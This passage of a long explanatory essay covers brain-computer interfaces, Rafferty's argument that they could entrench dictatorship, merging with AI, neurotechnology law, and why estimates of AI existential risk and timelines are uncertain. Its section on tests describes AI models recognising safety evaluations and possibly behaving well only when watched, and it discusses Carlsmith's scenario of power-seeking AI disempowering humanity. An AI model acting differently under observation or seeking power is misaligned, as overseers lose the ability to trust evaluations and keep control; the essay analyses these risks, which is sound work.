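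There, a program called a decoder turns the pulses into movement. It first has to learn what they mean, so the woman tries to follow a cursor that moves by itself while the program records which electrodes become busier for each direction. A simple decoder could then calculate the cursor's speed to the right as

$$v = \sum_i w_i\,(r_i - b_i).$$

Here r_i is the number of pulses per second at electrode i, b_i is the usual number, and w_i is a weight learned during the practice session. The weight is positive if the electrode records more pulses when she tries to move right, and negative if it records more when she tries to move left. A second sum gives the vertical speed. The decoder repeats this many times a second, and she corrects her aim as she watches the screen.

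The attempted movement doesn't have to involve a hand. Bradford Smith has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. According to R&D World's *Neuralink brain implant enables ALS patient speak again*, his imagined hand movements produced weak signals, but he could steer the cursor reliably by attempting small tongue movements.

Better software has sometimes mattered more than better electrodes. In 2016, a team led from the Swiss university EPFL got a paralysed monkey walking again with a device that used its brain activity to stimulate its nerves. The essay *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) credits this advance to machine learning that could decode the brain signals in real time.

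### The position in late 2026

Neuralink started late. A paralysed man was already using an implant to check email in 2004, and when American regulators allowed Neuralink to begin human trials, a strategist told STAT that the company was almost two decades behind its peers (*Neuralink can now study its brain implant in humans*, 2023). By November 2026, Neuralink reported more than 30 participants. On 25 November, it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, which it calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable interface (Engadget, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). A pivotal trial gathers the main evidence for a later application to sell a device.

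The FDA has approved the trial but not the product, as Antena 3's *Neuralink a primit aprobare în SUA pentru un implant* (2026) stresses, drawing on Newsweek. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) adds that each participant's involvement should last about 24 months, and that the FDA might then need 12 to 18 months to review an application. On those figures, sales could begin in late 2029 at the earliest, unless Neuralink applies before its participants have finished.

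Neuralink's users have controlled a cursor at about 8 to 10 bits a second, by the company's own measurements. Picking one square out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits, so 8 bits a second means roughly four correct picks every five seconds. An able-bodied person with a mouse is about as fast. Some volunteers have typed at up to 40 words a minute. Neuralink's *VOICE* study, which began in October 2025 with places for six people, is testing whether the implant can help people with severe speech impairments communicate.

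Rival companies have mostly chosen less invasive surgery. Synchron threads a device with 16 electrodes up the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. The device collects much less data, however. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface. The FDA has cleared that film for up to 30 days' use at a time, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Faces New FDA-Approved Rival In Precision Neuroscience*.

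China also has several programmes. In March 2025, a team in Shanghai implanted a device in a man who had lost all four limbs, and he learned to play chess and racing games with it. By then, a Beijing group had implanted its own device, Beinao No. 1, in three patients. Later that year, the government set targets of major technical advances by 2027 and a globally competitive industry by 2030.

### Why this does not yet raise intelligence

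A brain interface that only matches a computer mouse greatly helps people who cannot use a mouse, but no one else. To raise intelligence, an interface would have to improve memory or reasoning, and the evidence that interfaces can do this is poor. In 2012, Suthana and colleagues found that stimulating an area near the brain's memory centre helped seven epilepsy patients learn their way around a virtual town. Four years later, Jacobs and colleagues tried similar stimulation on 49 patients and found that it made memory worse.

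One obstacle is the small number of connections. The N1 has one electrode for about every 84 million neurons in the brain. Nobody knows how many electrodes enhancement would need, but it could be millions. Stevenson and Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, reaching even one million electrodes would take about 70 years, or ten doublings from the N1's count. Neuralink hopes to go much faster, with a target of more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028.

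Implants also damage tissue. A thread can tear small blood vessels as it goes in, and scar tissue may later form around it and weaken the signal. The brain also moves inside the skull. Within a month of surgery, Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, lost usable signals from about 85 per cent of his threads. The company improved his performance by changing how it processed the remaining signals, and it now places threads deeper.

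The hardest problem is that nobody knows how the brain encodes useful thoughts. Engineers can train a decoder for movement because they know where the target was on the screen, but they can't label a half-formed idea about a proof in the same way. Ideas also depend on what each person has learned, so the pattern for "inflation" in one brain may be of little use in another. Writing knowledge into a brain would be harder still, since engineers would have to know which connections to change.

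Related research uses brain tissue grown in a laboratory. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 neurons on a chip had got better at the video game *Pong*. That is just over a hundredth of the number in a mouse's brain, and a very simple program can play *Pong* well.

### Whether interfaces could make a dictatorship permanent

Totalitarian states have not lasted long so far. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, and China loosened its controls after Mao Zedong died. In a draft quoted by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether this was inherent in such states or luck. He thought a regime's survival depended on heirs who still believed in it, and heirs who can see freer countries may lose their faith. A world government would remove that comparison, so Caplan worried that people who wanted one to manage global risks might create a worse risk.

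Rafferty (2021) argues that brain-computer interfaces would make a dictatorship permanent even if it ruled only one country. Ordinary surveillance records what people do, but a careful official can hide what he thinks. A device that read attitudes would expose him before he found an ally. Brain stimulation could punish disloyal thoughts as they occurred, or prevent him from feeling anger at the state. Using the same methods on generals and party leaders would remove the threat of a coup. If the regime also had nuclear weapons to deter invasion, it would face little threat from inside or outside the country.

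Rafferty then argues that interfaces could make dictatorship permanent. Countries sometimes move between democracy and dictatorship in either direction. If interfaces stopped dictatorships from becoming democracies, each democratic collapse would be final, and over the centuries every country would become a dictatorship. This would be lock-in without a world government, so Rafferty calls interfaces a risk factor.

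The ratchet argument depends heavily on dictatorships being permanent. If each democracy had a 0.5 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, a figure invented for illustration, and no dictatorship ever ended, about 61 per cent of today's democracies would survive a century and fewer than 1 per cent would survive a thousand years. But if each dictatorship had even a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in any year, about one country in six would eventually be free at any given time. That world would be grim, but it would not be locked in, because countries would keep moving in both directions. The argument therefore holds only if the devices almost never fail, over centuries, in every country that uses them.

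It also needs an answer to Caplan's point about succession. Somebody has to control the devices, and that person can die, change his mind or lose the passwords to a rival. Rafferty answers that a ruler could put the devices in his heirs too. This would help him, but the engineers would still need enough freedom of thought to repair the system.

### Rafferty's probabilities

Rafferty's article gives no probabilities, but an earlier version from 2020 multiplied five:

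$$0.70 \times 0.30 \times 0.05 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \approx 0.0085.$$

These are his estimates of the chances that suitable devices become popular within a century, that some country uses them to control its people, that such regimes spread across the world, that they reach almost everybody, and that they last until humanity ends. Multiplying the estimates gives 0.85 per cent, which he rounded to 1 per cent. He meant them as lower bounds, and less cautious estimates gave 5.4 per cent.

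Rafferty compared this with Caplan's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, which Caplan recalled for Econlib (2008). Spread evenly, that is 0.5 per cent a century, so Rafferty concluded that brain-computer interfaces would almost double the risk.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Caplan's figure was his overall probability, and he had already mentioned brain scanning as a possible aid to dictators, so the two estimates overlap. Some of the regimes in Rafferty's calculation might also have arisen without interfaces. If the risk depends on technologies that arrive at particular times, there is no reason to spread it evenly over a thousand years.

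The inputs are guesses as well. Rafferty assumed a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2100, and reached 70 per cent for mind-reading and control by assuming they would be easier to develop. They now look harder, because AI developers can run thousands of experiments a day and brain surgeons cannot. If each of the first three numbers is three times too high, the result falls 27-fold, to about 0.03 per cent. Rafferty was moderately confident that his result was right to within a factor of ten, but nothing in the calculation justifies that confidence. The article's call for better baseline estimates is more reasonable.

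### How many people a dictator would have to implant

Critics object that Rafferty's scenario requires cheap, precise, two-way devices in nearly everyone. Today's implants need brain surgery, and the best of them read intended movements in a few dozen volunteers. Regulators might also confine implants to medicine, leaving no mass market to bring down the price.

One reply is that a ruler could start by monitoring the few thousand people able to organise a coup, and might not need surgery to do it. In *Who Owns Your Brain Data?*, Bailey reports that China's state electricity company requires tens of thousands of workers to wear helmets that read brainwaves to detect fatigue and other mental states. This shows that a state employer can impose brain monitoring on a large scale. However, fatigue changes the rhythm of the whole brain, and no similar change is known for disloyalty.

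Even a fairly accurate test would cause trouble for the regime. Suppose 1 per cent of a million officials are disloyal and a scanner is right 95 per cent of the time. It would catch 9,500 disloyal officials but also accuse 49,500 loyal ones. A ruler might accept these errors, since people could obey out of fear as long as they believed the scanner worked. But past dictatorships that relied on much the same fear still fell.

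Rafferty suggests several defences, including bans on non-medical implants, better headsets that only read brain activity, and cyberattacks to free people from implants they did not choose. Reliable mind-reading could also have good uses, such as letting leaders prove that they are keeping an arms treaty, if they agreed to use a device they had not tampered with. AI that watches people and replaces disobedient officials is probably the more immediate danger to free societies, because it does not need access to anyone's brain.

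### Whether merging with AI would protect humanity

Musk has argued that people need a much faster link to computers so that they can merge with AI and avoid being left behind. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* weighs the arguments for and against this idea. It calls a 2017 article by the blogger Tim Urban the most thorough argument in favor, but notes that the article is mostly about the devices themselves.

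The argument assumes that people are held back by how slowly they type and speak. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people act at only about 10 bits a second across tasks as different as typing and solving puzzles, although their senses take in around a billion. If that limit lies in thinking, a faster connection to a computer will not remove it. Their estimate covers only behaviour, so a device might get more information directly from the brain, but nobody has demonstrated this.

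A faster link would also leave the brain much the same while AI went on improving. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, expects that human enhancement could keep people level with advanced AI for no more than a few weeks or months. The AI would soon do almost all of the combined system's thinking. The system's owner would then gain by removing the person, who would only slow it down.

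Merging with an AI also doesn't give it good goals. A two-way link gives a misaligned system access to the brain of the person meant to restrain it, and people don't need surgery to benefit from one that already shares human goals. Smith's implant is a limited early example, because a language model suggests replies in the app he uses to talk. The suggestions keep him in conversations he would otherwise miss, but he controls the model by choosing among them, as he could with a keyboard.

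Shulman does see a narrower benefit, which is that enhanced people might make better decisions about the first advanced AI systems, including how to align them. But the enhancement would have to work before those systems arrived, and Neuralink's first pivotal trial is only now recruiting.

### Rules on neurotechnology

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. The standard, which is not binding on states, recommends that governments protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. It also advises against using neurotechnology on children for non-medical purposes and against employers using brain data to monitor productivity.

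Chile went further in 2021, amending its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that one of its headsets had collected from a former senator. In the United States, Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 that treat neural data as sensitive personal information, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These state laws mainly restrict companies, whereas Rafferty's argument concerns governments. Colorado's law also doesn't cover people in their role as employees.

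The European Union's AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from data about their bodies. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban would not cover a helmet that only checked whether its wearer was tired.

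## Why the probabilities and dates are so uncertain

Many more people have estimated the existential risk from AI than from brain-computer interfaces, but they are no closer to agreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe that range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Both have long careers in computing and access to the same research. Better data would settle only part of the disagreement, because the rest comes from the nature of the question.

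### No past cases to count

Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past rate from which to estimate the chance of extinction, whereas an insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down next year from the number that burned down last year. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, point out that arguments about unprecedented events have to be theoretical, and that nobody can check the estimates against experience.

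It is possible to get a number out of a record with no disasters in it. Under a rule proposed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has failed to happen in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that a naive use of this rule makes extinction at most about 1 per cent likely. A hundred centuries of survival, for example, would give 1/102 for the next century. But the answer depends on what counts as a trial. Counting the roughly 3,000 centuries our species has survived gives about 0.03 per cent for the next century, while counting only the eight full decades since the first atomic bomb gives 10 per cent for the next decade. AI that surpasses people at everything has never existed, so there are no trials to count and the rule gives 50 per cent, a figure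 that reflects only the lack of a record.

A record of survival is also biased, because nobody would be around to record a failure. This problem came up over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American machine that smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people feared it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that high-energy particles from space have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon.

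*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a flaw that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found in this reply in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, everyone able to think about the question would live on a planet that had survived, and would see the same reassuring record that we do. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by looking at when planets form. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

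This bias matters less for AI, which has hardly any track record yet, than for nuclear weapons, where it is a reason to take less comfort from having lived with them for 80 years.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Without past cases, people have to rely on arguments, and an argument can contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues express this model uncertainty in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

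$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk would then be one in 1,000. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

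or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

These numbers are invented, but a one in 1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

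An error can lie in the theory, in the model that applies it, or in the arithmetic. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. Kelvin couldn't have known about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

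Very small probabilities are hard to believe because the reasoning behind them may be wrong. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva spoke of a chance below 10^-40 that it would cause a black-hole disaster. Even a one in a billion chance of an error in his reasoning would be at least 10^31 times larger than the risk he described.

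Ord and colleagues accept that, for most estimates, an error in the argument could just as easily mean that the danger is smaller, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. A figure such as 5 per cent, which is typical for AI, could move either way. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the argument behind it is wrong. If the risk in that case is 1 per cent, the total falls to 3.8 per cent, and if it is 20 per cent, the total rises to 9.5 per cent. The result depends on P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is wrong, which is a guess about whatever the argument left out.

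Several independent arguments can make a conclusion more reliable. The main safety analysis for the Geneva collider gave three. Accepted physics implies that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge either, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If both arguments failed, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed certain old, dense stars that astronomers can still see. Nothing like those stars exists for AI, because no natural process has already tested whether it is dangerous.

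### Tests and secrets

Measurement could replace some of the guesswork, but several of the tests, including METR's, are now too easy to measure the best AI models accurately. A test can also miss an ability that a model already has if the testers haven't found the right way to prompt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how language models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

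Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognise them, and it might behave well only when it does. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that it thought someone was testing it, though this doesn't show that Claude was hiding anything. The possibility makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere, and that evidence could get weaker still as models become better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use.

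Outsiders may not get to test the most important systems. Seventeen of the 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If so, public forecasts will be based on weaker systems than the most important ones. People who know more about those systems often have a commercial reason not to publish, as when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment of its research.

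### What people think they are estimating

Vold and Harris note that researchers have no agreed definition of existential risk. Survey questions also often combine several outcomes. Someone who thinks extinction is 1 per cent likely and a permanent loss of human control another 9 per cent should answer 10 per cent to a question that covers both. A journalist might then report that answer as a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies.

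The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. AI Impacts contacted people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in the previous year, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 per cent. It randomly assigned respondents to different versions of some questions, which shows how much the wording matters.

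Forecasts can differ greatly depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. Grace and colleagues asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked another group the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are almost 70 years apart. Some respondents may have assumed that automating an occupation requires employers to adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only whether it was feasible.

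The questions about catastrophe have a similar problem. Grace and colleagues asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They asked another group how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause it, so the second group's median should have been lower, but it was twice as high.

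Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About 10 per cent of those invited responded, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. The table compares the surveys' answers with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
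| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 10% | 19.4% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
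| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |

The median for the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few change their minds. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority is very worried. Across the three versions of the question, 26 per cent of respondents in 2024 gave a chance of at least 25 per cent.

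The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament to improve on quick answers. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and spent months exchanging arguments. Few people on either side changed their minds much, and the AI experts' final median estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

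It's unclear which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within a year or two, such as who will win an election. The AI experts know the technology, but Grace and colleagues warn that knowing a subject doesn't make someone good at forecasting it.

The tournament's organisers also tested the effect of wording on college graduates. Estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. Psychologists call the pull of an early piece of information anchoring, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) lists it among many errors in reasoning. AI researchers are more used to small numbers and would probably be less affected. But answers that depend this heavily on context are hard to treat as measurements of a settled belief.

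The Institute now questions a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek version of a September Bloomberg article concluded that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the chance it will remains disturbingly high.

### Who does the forecasting

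People who forecast the effects of AI often have a stake in it. A company's staff might play down a danger to protect the business, or play it up to make the product seem powerful. Safety researchers depend on others taking the danger seriously. In *From Inside*, a video interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that their colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

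Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much such selection could matter. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered a slightly reworded version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer fell between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the AI researchers in 2023. The change in wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but worried people were also more likely to attend.

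The AI Impacts surveys have a milder form of this problem, because most of the people invited did not reply. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the characteristics they could check, but they couldn't check whether people who never answered held different opinions. The 2024 survey probably included too few staff from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

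Differences in what experts know add to the uncertainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. In the AI Impacts data, people who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. Thinking about the risks may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about them.

Even honest and well-informed forecasters can make the same mistake if they rely on the same assumptions. For example, several forecasts of AI progress extend the trend in METR's measurements. If that trend is a poor guide, their agreement is little better evidence than a single forecast. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being concerned about it. He tried to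 allow for this in his estimate but found it difficult.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to catastrophe into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The last two columns of the table show his first five estimates lowered and raised by ten percentage points.

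| Step | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that plans strategically and beats the best people at important tasks | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
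| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | about 2% | about 12% |

Carlsmith's own figure comes from

$$0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05.$$

Few people could say whether the third step deserves 40 or 50 per cent, yet being slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith at five steps more than doubles the overall probability. When he tried low and high values he found plausible, he got results from about 1 to 40 per cent. He also said that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, he raised that estimate to more than 10 per cent.

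The method can introduce errors. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the total. If someone gave 80 per cent to each of ten steps that were in fact certain, the product would be only about 11 per cent. People also find it hard to estimate a step as if the earlier ones had already happened. A world in which AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power would probably be worse at controlling AI than ours, and the estimate for the fifth step ought to reflect that.

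The estimate may also be too low, because a power-seeking system could cause a catastrophe without every step in the table being true. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for this. He also left out misuse, human coups and the other ways AI might do permanent harm. But he suspected that detailed pictures of the future like his usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways nobody discussed.

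### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasts of dates are just as scattered, partly because "human-level AI" has many definitions. These are some of the best known:

- AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a 50 per cent chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For every occupation, the date was 2098.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 in spring 2026, and its superforecasters 2047. The question was when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that this happens before 2100, to which the experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent.
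- On the forecasting website Metaculus, about 1,900 people had produced a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system by late July 2026. That system would have to pass several tests, including assembling a model car.
- Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence when Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* quoted him. The project's models rely heavily on METR's measurements. In April 2026, its forecasters estimated that the length of task AI can handle was doubling every four to four and a half months.

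A trend can be turned into a date only by choosing a threshold for it to reach. Suppose that AI could transform the economy once it could do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Going from 16-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks takes about seven doublings, which would take 28 months at four months each. At seven months each, the average pace METR measured from 2019 to 2025, it would take 49 months. That difference is small compared with the disagreement about whether a one-year task is the right threshold, or whether success on tidy software tasks is good evidence of what AI could do in the rest of the economy.

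Even professional forecasters can misreport their own results. Some questions put to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel ask members to predict how many of the others will later choose a particular description of events. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement of the panel, first reported one such answer as an ordinary probability, until a reader pointed out the mistake. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress most resembled a "rapid" scenario. If every expert were certain of that share, they would see no chance, rather than a 23 per cent chance, that most of the panel would choose "rapid".

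### How earlier forecasts have fared

The early enthusiasts were too optimistic. Good wrote in 1965 that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, still has a few years left.

More recently, forecasters have tended to expect progress too late. AI Impacts' surveys put the date for machines that can do every task at 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. In eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier survey with a median of 2040 to 2050 for a similar milestone, which is close to the 2024 estimate.

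Forecasts for individual tasks show the errors more clearly. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI claimed to have solved such a problem within three years. Experts still disagreed widely in 2025. A quarter of the Institute's panel gave at least an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2040, and another quarter gave no more than 30 per cent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

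Forecasts go out of date quickly too. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey began. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a result for a stronger model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. People who answered in late May therefore had different evidence from those who answered in April.

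These results don't establish that the people most worried about AI are right about catastrophe. Epoch AI looked at a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The two groups can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what would follow from them, so a good record on short-term questions is weak evidence about who is right on the long-term ones.

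A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety there, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes policymakers racing to impose new safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development the same week. By November, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026).

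Hubinger's estimate was one of many possible causes of these reactions, and the July break-in at Hugging Face was probably a bigger one. But if companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, nobody will be able to tell whether the warning was wrong or it worked. Predictions that AI will soon be enormously powerful can also attract investment that helps make them true.

A partial solution is to specify how people will respond to the risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, included a scenario in which governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. It also described each level of severity in terms of physical injury, damage to infrastructure, financial loss and less tangible harms, so that "severe" would mean roughly the same thing to everyone. Specifying the response and the severity levels makes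 the experts' answers easier to compare, though the answers may still be wrong.

### The other technologies

There are no comparable estimates for the other intelligence-related technologies. No survey has asked thousands of geneticists or neuroscientists how likely their work is to cause an existential catastrophe. Rafferty's estimate for brain-computer interfaces is the product of five guesses. Schons has estimated when brain emulation might arrive, but not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. There is still dispute over whether drugs and embryo selection would raise or lower existential risk.

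This gap makes it hard to rank the technologies. Comparing a survey result for AI with a single author's number for brain implants mostly compares how much attention each technology has received. A missing estimate is not evidence that the risk is small, but most of these technologies are progressing slowly, which is some evidence that any danger from them is further away.

### Whether to use such numbers at all

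In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. The forecaster could count similar cases, as insurers do, calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they track an asteroid, or rely on judgement. Extinction by AI has no similar cases and no such theory, so only judgement is left, and checking anyone's judgement about very rare events would take a huge number of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government owes its citizens better reasons than a guess before it restricts what they can do.

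Critics are largely right that these estimates are unreliable. In the surveys, a change of wording can double an answer or move a date by decades, and Carlsmith's total is sensitive to differences in its inputs that nobody could defend. Reporting such numbers with a decimal point makes them look more precise than they are.

However, somebody still has to decide what to do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against launching in cold weather, but they had no large trials to support a probability. The paper argues that rough, contested judgements are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. The comparison is imperfect, because the engineers had examined seals damaged on earlier flights, and there is no known case of a civilisation losing control of its AI to study. But the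 point about decisions holds even when the evidence is weaker. A government that lets companies build whatever they like has treated the risk as low enough to accept, even if it never states a probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that freedom is the default, and that people who want restrictions have to prove their case. That principle is reasonable for most products, but hardly anyone would apply it to a private nuclear weapon, so applying it to AI assumes that AI is more like most products. Refusing to give a probability leaves that assumption in place and makes it harder to challenge.

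In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe that when uncertainty is extreme, support for a claim may have to come from theoretical arguments instead of direct measurements. People can still check those arguments for gaps. Carlsmith gave numbers largely to make his reasons easier to dispute. A critic who lowered the probability of his fifth step from 40 per cent to 4 per cent would have to explain why people would almost always regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster. Carlsmith and the critic could usefully debate that explanation even if they trusted neither of their overall estimates.

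## Rules for choosing when probabilities are unreliable

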